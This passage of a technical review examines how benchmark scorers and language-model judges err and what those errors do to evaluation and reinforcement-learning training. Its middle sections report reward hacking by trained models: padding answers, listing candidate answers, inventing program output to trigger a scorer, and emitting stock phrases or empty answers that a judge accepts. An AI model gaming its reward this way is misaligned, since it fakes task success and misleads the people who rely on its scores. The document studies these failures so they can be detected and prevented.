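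The judge compares only the pairs that the similarity step produces, and that step can match a system's triple to the wrong key triple. Suppose the key records that the board discussed a merger and that it rejected the merger, and a system returns only (the board; dismissed; the merger). "Dismissed" means "rejected" here but looks more like "discussed", so the similarity is 0.93 with the wrong key triple and 0.78 with the right one. The judge would correctly mark the pair as a mismatch, since dismissing a merger isn't the same as discussing it, and the system would get no credit for a true fact.

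Asking the judge about every possible pair would solve this but require many more comparisons. Sun and colleagues' uncleaned web pages average 121 key triples each. If a system returned as many, the judge would have to compare about 14,600 pairs per page instead of 121.

The judge also has no access to the source. If the key contains the false triple (two hydrophobic particles; come; very close), the judge should accept an output that repeats it, because the two triples mean the same thing. A true fact missing from the key still counts against a system that extracts it. If the key and the output both omit a fact, the judge has no triple to compare, and neither precision nor recall changes.

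### Fuzzy and judged scores for the same systems

Liu and colleagues report both scores for ten systems. Four read each page directly, and the other six write a program from one page and run it on similar pages. The table shows the six highest-scoring systems of the ten.

| System | Fuzzy F1 (rank) | Judged F1 (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct | 53.4 (1) | 40.4 (1) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, program | 52.0 (2) | 34.3 (3) |
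| GPT-OSS-20B, direct | 49.8 (3) | 34.9 (2) |
| GPT-4o, program | 44.5 (4) | 24.4 (6) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, direct | 43.5 (5) | 29.9 (5) |
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct | 42.3 (6) | 29.9 (4) |

Across all ten systems, the correlation between fuzzy F1 and judged F1 is 0.957. Liu and colleagues conclude that the judge gives slightly lower scores but shows the same trend. The drop is more than slight, at 8.5 to 20 points and 14 on average. It is also proportionally larger for the program-writing systems, which keep only 48% to 66% of their fuzzy F1 when a judge checks the pairs, while the direct systems keep 69% to 76%. Someone who used fuzzy F1 to choose between the two approaches would therefore overrate the programs.

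A cruder fuzzy score can reverse a ranking. Sun and colleagues also compared each system's whole list of triples with the whole key, as two long strings. On pages from unfamiliar websites, a fine-tuned Llama model scored 39.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 32.7 and GPT-4o 30.9. Their judged F1 scores put them in the opposite order, at 23.9, 24.5 and 28.3. Fine-tuning had probably taught Llama to imitate the annotators' wording and layout.

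### How far to trust the judge's verdicts

Sun and colleagues checked the judge by comparing its verdicts with their own on 150 randomly chosen pairs, and the verdicts agreed on 95%. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be from about 90% to 98%. They don't report whether the judge's mistakes were mostly acceptances or rejections. Liu and colleagues rely on the same check, although they use a later version of the model.

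An example that Liu and colleagues print in full suggests that the judge can do much worse on a particular page. The page describes an investment fund's filing with the US financial regulator and lists its documents. The key gives the size of one document as (certs.htm; Size; 24222). The extraction program found the number but gave the name of the whole filing as the subject, and it made the same mistake for every document and share class on the page.

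The judge gave this output a precision of 50.0% and a recall of 53.3%. The output has 32 triples and the key has 30, so the judge must have accepted 16 pairs. But only six output triples agree with a key triple in all three slots, and a seventh nearly does. The judge therefore accepted at least nine wrong triples. Without them, precision would be at most 22% and recall at most 23%.

Liu and colleagues list the wrong subjects among the program's errors, so the judge probably accepted many of them. One page isn't enough to tell how common this is, but a program tends to repeat a mistake on every row of a table, so if the judge misses that kind of mistake once, it may miss it many times.

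### Which way do different checkers err?

*Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, compares the errors of rules, software tests and language-model judges. On mathematics, rule-based checkers err almost entirely by rejecting correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Settings also matter, with four configurations of widely used checkers accepting between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

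Huang and colleagues found that the recall of these rule-based checkers fell to 0.78 on the hardest of their four sets of mathematics questions, and below 0.6 on general science. Recall was also lower for answers by stronger models. These models solve harder problems, whose answers are more difficult for fixed rules to recognise. Rule-based checkers can therefore understate how much models have improved.

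Rule-based checkers can also accept wrong answers. The review describes one that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more.

Software tests check a program's results on a set of examples, so a faulty program passes if none of them exposes the fault. When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, 80-fold, pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. The original tests of another benchmark, MBPP, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the larger set was sometimes too strict. In one study, 61.9% of the tests written by a language model were defective and rejected a solution known to be correct.

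Language-model judges lean towards accepting. The review cites a study in which a judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. If a is a model's true accuracy, its expected score is

- measured accuracy = a × (1 − share of right answers rejected) + (1 − a) × share of wrong answers accepted

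If these error rates were the same for every model, three models would score as follows:

| True accuracy | Score from the rules | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 49% |
| 60% | 54% | 64% |
| 90% | 81% | 79% |

The rules lower every score by about a tenth. The judge raises the weakest model's score by 19 points and lowers the strongest model's by 11, which halves the gap between them. Averaging over more questions wouldn't remove these errors, because they are systematic.

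Other judges err in the opposite direction. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to spot. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern with naturally occurring errors. They ran a seven-billion-parameter model on answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, about 17% of which were correct. The model rejected 41% of the right answers but accepted only about 3% of the wrong ones.

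The review concludes that whether a checker tends to accept bad outputs or reject good ones depends on what it tests and who built it, rather than on its type. The exceptions support this, so a benchmark should report both error rates for its own checker, measured on the kind of output it will score. Judges can also be led to accept empty answers. Adding more judges is a weak safeguard because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study in the review, a panel of nine leading models was worth about two independent votes.

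### Judges against human labels

Even so, judges agree with right-or-wrong labels far more often than rules do. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) compares checkers on four benchmarks of labelled answers. Exact match averaged 57% accuracy, a popular rule-based checker 66%, and GPT-5.4 Mini, a small commercial model, 91%.

Some of the remaining disagreements are about what the question requires. Zhao and colleagues point out that writing 1 + 3.14 for 1 + π is wrong in an exact calculation but may be acceptable in an applied problem. They grouped a judge's recurring errors and wrote rules based on them, some as code that runs before the judge. The rules raised GPT-5.4 Mini's average to 93%. The judges of triples described above have less information, since they see neither a question nor a source text.

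Judges can also be very small. In *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained OmniEval Verifier, a judge with 0.6 billion parameters that runs on an ordinary processor and gives a short explanation with each verdict. They tested it on 1,566 answers with human-verified labels.

| Judge | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.4 |
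| GPT-5.5 | 90.2 |
| OmniEval Verifier | 85.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (the verifier before training) | 56.1 |

Lee and colleagues gave priority to disputed cases when they chose the test answers, so all these judges would probably do better on ordinary answers. The verifier's lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 is small enough to be due to chance. The verifier's 85% accuracy doesn't show whether it more often accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones.

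The verifier's main advantage is that it depends less on the format of an answer. One evaluation toolkit scored Qwen2.5-Omni-7B at 88.4 on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about images, when the prompt specified the form of the answer. With a general prompt, the score was 0.0 because the toolkit's rules could no longer parse the answers. The verifier scored the model at 88.4 with the first prompt and 87.1 with the second.

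The verifier is much less convincing on programs, which it can read but not run. On MBPP, it accepted 76% to 87% of the programs written by three models, but only 50% to 54% passed the tests. It also ranked the models in the opposite order from the tests, although their test results differed little. Lee and colleagues call such gaps informative because the two scores measure different things, but a program that fails a sound test is wrong, however plausible it looks. Faulty tests or programs that the test software couldn't read could explain some of the gap. Even so, the verifier's score alone is poor evidence that the code works.

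### Agreement with people and resistance to manipulation

A judge may agree with people about ordinary outputs and still give higher scores for changes that add nothing. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, test the two properties separately. They used seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions, and ran three kinds of test:

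- **Correlation:** do the scores rise and fall with human ratings? Four of the datasets have suitable ratings.
- **Degradation:** does the score fall when a text loses information, for example when every other sentence is deleted?
- **Manipulation:** does the score stay the same or fall when someone changes the style or tone of a text, or adds filler, without adding information?

| Scorer | Correlation with people | Degradations missed (of 37) | Manipulations rewarded (of 30) |
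|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.30 to 0.62 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.32 to 0.57 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.21 to 0.53 | 10 | 26 |
| Whole-text comparison | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Statement-level comparison | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

Language-model judges had the highest correlations with human ratings on all four datasets. BLEU's correlations ranged from −0.33 to 0.26, so on one set of peer reviews it tended to give higher scores to the reviews that people rated lower. But each judge gave manipulated text significantly higher scores in at least 18 of the 30 manipulation tests.

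Some of the significant increases were modest. Rewording conference reviews raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores by 0.25 standard deviations and GPT-5-mini's by 0.17. A reworded review may be clearer, and people might rate it higher too. Xu and colleagues didn't collect human ratings of the altered texts, so some of the increases may not be errors.

The same problem affects their most striking result. One degradation replaces a text with a fluent one that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from limited information, such as a paper's abstract. The strongest judges often preferred these replacements, and on a set of medical questions the scores Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave rose by 1.18 standard deviations. For questions, however, the limited information was the question itself, which is often all a model needs, so some replacements may have been better answers than the originals.

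The two comparison methods in the table try to avoid rewarding style by estimating mutual information, a measure of how much one text reveals about another. If X is an output, Y is its reference and σ is any way of rewriting X without further information about Y, then

- I(σ(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Rewriting therefore can't increase the true value. A scorer can only estimate that value, but if its estimate is always within ε, rewriting can raise the expected score by at most 2ε. Nobody knows ε for an arbitrary kind of rewriting, so Xu and colleagues also ran the tests.

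In the whole-text method, a model judges whether the output and its reference describe the same item, then does the same for the output and an unrelated reference. The score is the first answer minus the second. The method rewarded no manipulations, partly because it detects so few changes to the text. A scorer that gave every text the same mark would also pass all 30 manipulation tests, but it would fail every degradation test.

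The statement-level method doesn't have this weakness. It splits each reference into separate claims and asks a model whether the output supports them:

- score = support for claims in the matching reference − support for claims in an unrelated reference

Generic filler tends to support both references or neither, so it adds little to the difference. This method missed only three degradations. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the method rather than the model, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was easy to manipulate as an ordinary judge but not when making these comparisons.

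The method gives up some agreement with human judgments, and it can miss invented facts. It checks whether the output supports the reference's claims, but not whether the reference supports the output's claims. If an answer covers everything in the reference and then adds an invented fact, the invention doesn't lower the score unless it contradicts one of those claims or happens to support the unrelated reference.

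## What happens when a model is trained to raise the score?

A scorer that overlooks added material does little harm to a benchmark if few outputs contain any. It can do much more harm when developers use the score to train a model, because training changes what the model writes.

In reinforcement learning with a scored answer, a model writes several answers to the same question and a scorer gives each one a number, called the reward. The training program then adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), calculates for each answer

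- advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes eight wrong answers to a hard question, and the scorer accepts one of them by mistake. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 2.65 and each of the other seven −0.38. If the scorer had accepted four of the eight, each of the four would have an advantage of only 1. GRPO therefore reinforces an accepted answer most strongly when few answers are accepted, whether or not the scorer was right.

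Training also produces many outputs. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) taught language models to use a search engine by generating 16 responses to each of 8,148 questions, or about 130,000 in all. If one response in a thousand fooled the scorer, a benchmark score would rise by only 0.1 points, but a training run of this size would include about 130 such responses for the model to learn from. They would become more common as the model learned. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns more reward in this way without getting better at the task.

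### Rewarding recall

Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MASKSEARCH*, saw this happen with an overlap score. They trained models to look up facts with a search tool, first by filling in blanks in Wikipedia passages and then by answering questions. Half of the reward was for following the required format and half was for the answer. They tried three ways of scoring the answer with a seven-billion-parameter model:

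| Reward for the answer | What the model learned to do | Points behind the judge reward |
|---|---|---|
| Token recall | add a lot of irrelevant text | 34.71 |
| Token recall with a length penalty | list candidate answers | 19.48 |
| Verdict of a language-model judge (0 or 1) | neither of these | – |

Adding a word to an answer can raise its token recall but never lower it. Long triples benefit from the same bias in extraction benchmarks, but the systems' outputs were fixed in that case, whereas here the answers grew longer during training.

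The gaps of 34.71 and 19.48 points are probably too large, because the same judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, supplied the reward and evaluated the results, which gives an advantage to a model trained to satisfy it. But anyone can see the padding and the lists in the answers without relying on the judge.

The length penalty explains the lists. Wu and colleagues defined the reward as

- reward = recall − 0.2 × log₂(answer length / (8 × reference length))

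where the logarithm counts as 0 if it is negative and as 4 if it is more than 4. An answer that contains the whole reference therefore earns:

| Answer length / reference length | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | 0 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 32 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 64 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 128 or more | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The penalty is zero until the answer is eight times as long as the reference, so a model can list eight candidates, each as short as the reference, without penalty. Suppose the most likely candidate has a 40% chance of being right and seven others have 5% each. If wrong candidates share no words with the reference, the first candidate alone scores 0.40 on average, while the full list scores 0.75. A ninth candidate would lower the score by only 0.034, so adding it raises the average if it has more than a 3.4% chance of being right. Even an answer hundreds of times as long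 as the reference scores 0.2 if it contains the reference, which is more than a short wrong answer scores.

A stricter penalty could have stopped this. If it had started at one reference length instead of eight, the list of eight would have received a penalty of 0.6 and a score of only 0.15. But it would also have penalized every correct answer written as a full sentence.

Wu and colleagues used the judge's verdict as the reward but report their main results in token recall. With the largest Qwen model they trained, their best version averages 71.0 over six datasets, against 67.7 for the best method without the fill-in-the-blank stage. Training on a judge's verdicts encourages padded answers less than training on recall would, but recall scores can't show whether the 3.3-point gain came from better answers or longer ones.

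### Does exact match make answers longer or shorter?

Two other teams that trained search models in 2025 seem to disagree about how exact match affects the length of answers. In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used a language model to imitate the search engine during training. In early trials with a reward they call exact match, their model wrote excessively long answers, which were more likely to include the right one. Song and colleagues found that exact match led to shorter responses than containment match or F1 did.

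The most likely explanation is that the two teams used the same name for different rules. Padding can raise the score under containment match but not under strict exact match. Sun and colleagues define exact match strictly for their evaluation but don't say which rule they used for the trial reward, and the behaviour they describe fits containment. Song and colleagues tested both rules and found that containment, unlike strict exact match, often led to long responses with irrelevant information around the right answer.

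The teams also measured length differently. Sun and colleagues describe the length of the final answer, while Song and colleagues' charts show the length of the whole response, including the reasoning. F1 produced the longest responses in their comparison and also the best average result, so long responses aren't necessarily padded. The table shows the percentage of final answers that contained the reference on three datasets of multi-step questions.

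| Reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 62.0 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 39.7 |
| Containment match | 65.0 | 59.2 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| F1 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 52.8 | 60.6 |

The model trained on containment did almost as well as the one trained on F1. Padding was not the main reason, because the model also averaged 50.5% on exact match, which a padded answer would fail. Song and colleagues' format rule probably limited padding, since it allowed only a short final answer and any response that broke the format lost two points.

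Both teams chose F1 as their reward. It discourages long lists much more than the length penalty in MaskSearch does. If a model lists k candidates of equal length with no words in common, and one is right, F1 is 2/(k + 1). A list of eight scores 0.22, but a list of two still scores 0.67. Listing two candidates instead of one therefore raises the expected score whenever the second is more than half as likely to be right as the first.

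F1 also rewards near misses. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, collected examples from a model that answers questions by searching the web:

| Reference | Answer | Right? | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 1943 | June 3, 1943 | no | 0.67 |
| Lauren McGraw Wagner | Laurel McGraw Wagner | no | 0.67 |
| the Trojan side | Trojans | yes | 0 |
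| 2 | Second | yes | 0 |

When Wan and colleagues replaced the F1 reward with the verdicts of a cheap judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the resulting model did substantially better. A stronger model from the same family evaluated the results, and the two judges agreed on 97.6% of 1,176 answers, so the evaluation probably misses many of the same errors as the reward. But the researchers checked 100 of the evaluator's verdicts by hand and mostly agreed with them, which makes their result more convincing than the similar one in MaskSearch.

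### A strict reward can leave too little to learn from

Exact match gives no credit for a wrong date, but it also gives no credit for getting closer to the right one. In September 2026, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, tested how much this matters for a model with only 0.8 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO on multi-step questions, using three rewards:

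- exact match
- token F1
- token F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for any response in the right format

They trained the model three times with each reward, each time with a different random seed, which sets the order of the questions and the random choices in the model's responses. The table shows the best exact-match score within the first 180 training steps, averaged over seven benchmarks. The untrained model scored 0.092.

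| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with a minimum | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |

The exact-match reward came last with every seed, even though the models were also tested on exact match. If the choice of reward made no difference, a reward named in advance would come last every time with a chance of 1 in 27, and the chance that any one of the three would do so is 1 in 9. The result is therefore suggestive but not strong evidence, and the exact-match reward may just take longer to work. With seed 44, the only seed trained for about 310 steps, the model trained on exact match rose to a score of 0.318, slightly above the 0.309 for the model trained on F1 with a minimum.

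Jayadas and colleagues suspect that the cause is how GRPO compares answers. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Early in training, fewer than 5% of the answers were exact matches. With five answers per question, all five would fail at least 77% of the time, and more often if the successes came mostly from a few easy questions. F1 can still give five wrong answers different rewards, depending on how many words each shares with the reference. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't record how much the rewards varied within groups.

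On the multi-step benchmarks, the model trained on exact match failed to finish 22.8% of its responses, compared with 12.7% for the model trained on F1 and 5.0% for the one trained on F1 with a minimum. An unfinished response and a wrong answer both earn zero under exact match, so training on it does less to encourage finishing. Among responses that finished after two searches, however, the exact-match model scored slightly higher than the other two.

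Partial credit doesn't always help. Jayadas and colleagues cite a study of larger models in which an F1 reward did worse than exact match because the model stopped answering. Their own training logs also show why rewards are a poor measure of progress. With seed 44, F1 with a minimum reached the highest reward of the three (0.358, against 0.216 for exact match) but the lowest rate of exact matches during training (20.5%, against 21.6%). The minimum had raised the reward by giving credit to wrong answers in the right format.

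### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a scorer accepts or rejects each answer and makes its mistakes at random. It accepts any wrong answer with probability f and rejects any right one with probability n. The expected rewards are

- right answer: 1 − n
- wrong answer: f

If a share a of the answers is right, the mean reward is a(1 − n) + (1 − a)f. Subtracting it from the two expected rewards gives

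- right answer: (1 − a) × (1 − f − n)
- wrong answer: −a × (1 − f − n)

A perfect scorer would give 1 − a and −a. Random errors therefore multiply the training signal by

- J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The standard deviation depends on the errors too, so the scaling is exact only before this division.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a model will improve during training if J is positive, drift without learning if J is zero, and get worse if J is negative. When Rad and colleagues trained a model to write Python programs and added artificial errors to the scorer, accuracy rose or fell as the sign of J predicted. The error rates measured on MATH-500 give a J of about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language-model judge. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with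 a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps.

They conclude that random scoring errors change how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, as long as J is positive. In their mathematical model, that holds if training continues indefinitely, but real training runs end. By their formulas, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² with a perfect scorer, where t is training time, but only in proportion to 1/t if the scorer rejects some right answers. Late in training, reducing the share of wrong answers to a hundredth of its current level would therefore require multiplying the total training time by 10 with the perfect scorer and by 100 with the other.

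*Checking the Checkers* collects experiments showing that scoring errors lower a model's results when the budget is limited. In Rad and colleagues' tests at a J of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were rejections of correct answers and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones, compared with 20.8 without errors. J weights the two kinds of error equally, so it can't explain the difference. Scoring errors also affect some models more than others. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the scorer gave the opposite reward on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4.

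### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The derivation of J assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be marked correct. Padding breaks that assumption because it makes the false-positive rate depend on what the model writes, so training can raise that rate.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this with arithmetic problems, whose right answers they could always compute. They deliberately gave the scorer various faults and tracked the models' true accuracy. Random errors mostly just delayed learning, as did a rule that rejected right answers in a common format. When the scorer rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. Models suffered lasting damage when the scorer accepted wrong answers of a kind they could learn to produce.

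In two of the tests, the scorer accepted any response that contained a particular word. *Checking the Checkers* reports a final accuracy of 85.6% with a correct scorer, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the model opened its responses with the word and still solved most problems. With "python", it learned to write a program and make up its output. For 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, one such response gave −33.054 instead of the correct answer, 79.637.

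The models began at about 20% accuracy, so training with the "python" rule destroyed an ability they already had. J can't predict this loss because the scorer never rejected a right answer, which made J equal to 1 − f, and that can't be negative. J also averages over all wrong answers, while the training favoured one kind. At the start, a real calculation earned the reward about one time in five, while a response containing "python" earned it every time. Training therefore favoured made-up programs, and once nearly every response was a made-up program, a right answer earned no more than a wrong one.

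Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how often a model produced the trigger at the start and on whether the responses containing it tended to be right. The scorer's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. When one scorer accepted any answer close enough to the right one, above or below, the models stopped improving too early. Another scorer accepted near misses on only one side, so it made fewer errors at first, but it led to worse results, probably because the models learned to answer too high or too low.

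Using a correct scorer for every tenth step largely repaired the cases in which learning had stalled. Where accuracy had collapsed, the researchers needed the correct scorer for every second step.

A language-model judge can also have triggers that make it accept bad answers. The judge rewards that worked in MaskSearch and for Wan and colleagues may therefore not be safe in a longer run or with another judge. *Checking the Checkers* describes a training run in which the judge tended to accept stock openings, and 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned within about 170 steps to submit empty answers.

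## How can a benchmark be built and read so that wrong outputs do not pass?

Training can teach a model to exploit a scorer's weaknesses, but the people who build a benchmark can find many of them first. A reasonable procedure has seven steps:

| Step | Fault it detects or prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score a trivial system | credit for padding, blanks or guesses | a few lines of code |
| 2. Score pairs of outputs that differ only in truth | a scorer that can't tell true from false | about a day of writing |
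| 3. Count facts, not words | partial credit for false or missing facts | a list of wordings, or a judge |
| 4. Report false, irrelevant and missing facts separately | a total that hides what went wrong | more detailed labels |
| 5. Audit the key | errors and gaps in the key | expert time |
| 6. Label a sample of matches by hand | unknown error rates in the scorer | a few hundred labels per system |
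| 7. Publish results under more than one matching rule | conclusions that depend on the rule | almost nothing |

A benchmark builder can test the scorer with trivial systems that copy the source, leave every answer blank or give the same answer every time. Any credit they earn is due to a fault in the scorer or the key. Munchkin, the 25-line program that returned whole sentences, exposed OIE2016 in this way. Dwivedi and Soni's fuzzy rule for product descriptions would fail the test of giving the same answer every time. By their formula, the one-letter answer "e" is a perfect match for any value that contains an "e", including four of the eight values they print as examples ("Queen", "65 inches", "Mesh" and "Purple").

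In the second step, the builder makes a false copy of a true output by dropping a "not", swapping two names, changing a number or removing a condition. The true output should score higher in every pair, and a tie counts as a failure. Some of the true outputs should be paraphrases of the answer key, because otherwise exact-match scoring would easily pass the test. The test covers only the kinds of error that the builder thought of.

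To count whole facts, a scorer must recognise the same fact in different wordings. It can use a long list of accepted wordings, which is slow to write, or a judge, which makes its own errors.

Reporting each kind of fault separately matters because systems that make different errors can have the same F1. Suppose a text states 15 facts. One system returns 12 of them and three false ones, and another returns ten of them and nothing false. Both have an F1 of 0.80, but someone filling a knowledge base would probably prefer the second. Irrelevant facts need their own label because they are true and may count as correct or incorrect in precision, depending on the answer key.

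People who didn't write the answer key should audit it by comparing a sample of its entries with the source and looking for facts it leaves out. Facts that several systems return but the key lacks are a good place to start.

For the sixth step, people should label by hand whether each output is true according to the source, without seeing the scorer's verdict. Lamarche and Langlais's hand-labelled matches for BenchIE-FL show that this is practical. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting how often a judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects, overall and for each line of its checklist, with a margin of error. The sample must include outputs that the scorer rejected. Dwivedi and Soni checked only answers that their fuzzy rule had accepted, so they couldn't tell how many right answers the rule rejects.

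The last step requires only stored outputs. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026) gives an example from the FinReason Cup competition, whose organisers published one system's results on 680 cases under two judges. Compared with a deterministic judge, the official judge recorded nine more correct answers, 47 fewer extraction errors (27 instead of 74) and 37 more calculation errors. A developer who saw only one set of results could easily work on the wrong problem. For another system, the official judge accepted two fewer answers than the deterministic one, so it was not always more lenient.

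### ExtractBench: a rule for each field

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these steps. The benchmark, which the company Contextual AI released in February 2026, tests whether a model can read a PDF and fill in a schema, a list of named fields with a description of each. Its 35 documents are loan agreements, research papers, résumés, sports results and companies' financial reports. Models return their answers in JSON, a standard text format for structured data.

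No single matching rule suits every field, so the schema declares one for each:

| Kind of field | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | the number of an agreement | exact match |
| Amount | the size of a loan | within 0.1% |
| Text that may contain typing errors | a misspelled name | at least 80% similar by character edits |
| Name or free text | "ABC Corp" for "ABC Corporation" | a judge's score of at least 0.7 |
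| List of records | the conditions of a loan | a judge pairs the records in any order, and the scorer then applies each field's own rule |

The scorer also distinguishes a field that the model left out from one that it marked as empty. It counts an omission when the key has a value and the output lacks the field, and a hallucination when the key marks the field as empty and the output has a value. This distinction is useful, but it depends on the key. If a model finds a value that an annotator overlooked, the scorer counts it as a hallucination.

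The thresholds leave room for wrong answers. On a loan of $1 billion, the 0.1% tolerance would accept an error of up to $1 million. The fuzzy rule lets two characters in ten differ, so "2024-03-15" would pass for "2024-05-15" if a schema used that rule for a date. The biggest unknown is the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ferguson and colleagues don't report either of its error rates, so readers can't tell how many wrong answers score above 0.7. They also give no figures for agreement between the three annotators, who spent 68 hours on the key.

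Six models made 210 attempts to fill in the schemas, and 107 of them (51%) produced valid JSON that fitted the schema. The share of fields that passed depends heavily on which fields one counts:

| Fields counted | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| All fields, with those in invalid outputs counted as failures | 4.6% |
| The same, without the financial reports | 28.0% |
| Only fields in valid outputs | 72.9% |

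The schema for the financial reports has 369 fields, and no model produced a valid output for any of the seven reports. These reports account for 84% of the fields in the first row, so the 4.6% mostly reflects that failure. Many outputs were invalid for reasons that had little to do with finding facts. Of the 103 invalid outputs, 31 contained a stray comma that strict JSON doesn't allow, and 20 came from the Claude models' limit of 100 pages per PDF.

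The 72.9% probably overestimates how well the models extract facts, because valid outputs came mostly from the easier documents. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy in valid outputs (80.4%), but 10 of its 13 valid outputs were for loan agreements, the easiest type. When invalid outputs count as failures, it ranks fourth of the six models.

ExtractBench also shows that a unit of scoring can be too large. It counts a whole list as one field, even if the list contains more than a hundred citations. For sports results, 90% of the outputs were valid but only 12.5% of the fields passed. According to Ferguson and colleagues, the scorer failed lists of athletes for differences in structure even when most of the values were right.

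The six models are old by late-2026 standards. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) reports results for newer ones on an unrelated benchmark of the same name, which the company LlamaIndex released in July. Its rules are simpler, with no judge and a requirement that each value equal the one in the key after the scorer has tidied dates and spaces. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those of more than 50. Zhang and colleagues could tell from the separate precision and recall scores that models lost points on long documents mainly by dropping whole records, not by misreading values.

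This second ExtractBench has weaknesses that the procedure would reveal. It treats an omitted field as empty and gives credit if the key is empty too, so a system that returns nothing earns a point for every blank field in the key. At most about 16% of the fields on the hand-checked forms are blank, which limits this unearned credit. For other real documents, a value went into the key if several extraction systems agreed on it, so a mistake they all made would go in too. LlamaIndex's own product ranks first with 95.6%, two points ahead of Codex with GPT-5.5. An independent audit of the key would make that lead more convincing.

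### Correcting a measured score

Hand labels also make it possible to correct a score. Let a be the system's true accuracy, and let n and f be the scorer's false-negative and false-positive rates. As with the mathematics checkers, the score to expect is

- observed accuracy = a × (1 − n) + (1 − a) × f

Collecting the terms with a gives

- observed accuracy = f + a × (1 − n − f)

and therefore

- a = (observed accuracy − f) / (1 − n − f)

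Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. The correction's denominator, J, is also the factor by which random scoring errors weaken the training signal.

In the following example, systems A and B each answer 1,000 questions. The scorer rejects 10% of the right answers from both, but it accepts 5% of A's wrong answers and 30% of B's.

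| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 500 |
| Right answers accepted | 540 | 450 |
| Wrong answers | 400 | 500 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 150 |
| Observed accuracy | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Corrected accuracy | (0.56 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.60 | (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50 |

B ranks first although it gave 100 fewer right answers.

With B's error rates, the scorer overstates any accuracy below 75% and understates any above it. In simulations with these rates and 200 hand labels, Lee and colleagues found that the usual margin of error around the raw score almost never included the true accuracy, while the margin around the corrected score included it about 95% of the time.

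### Why each system needs its own error rates

It is tempting to measure a scorer's error rates once and use them for every system. But if two systems share the same n and f, subtracting one corrected score from the other leaves

- corrected gap = observed gap / (1 − n − f)

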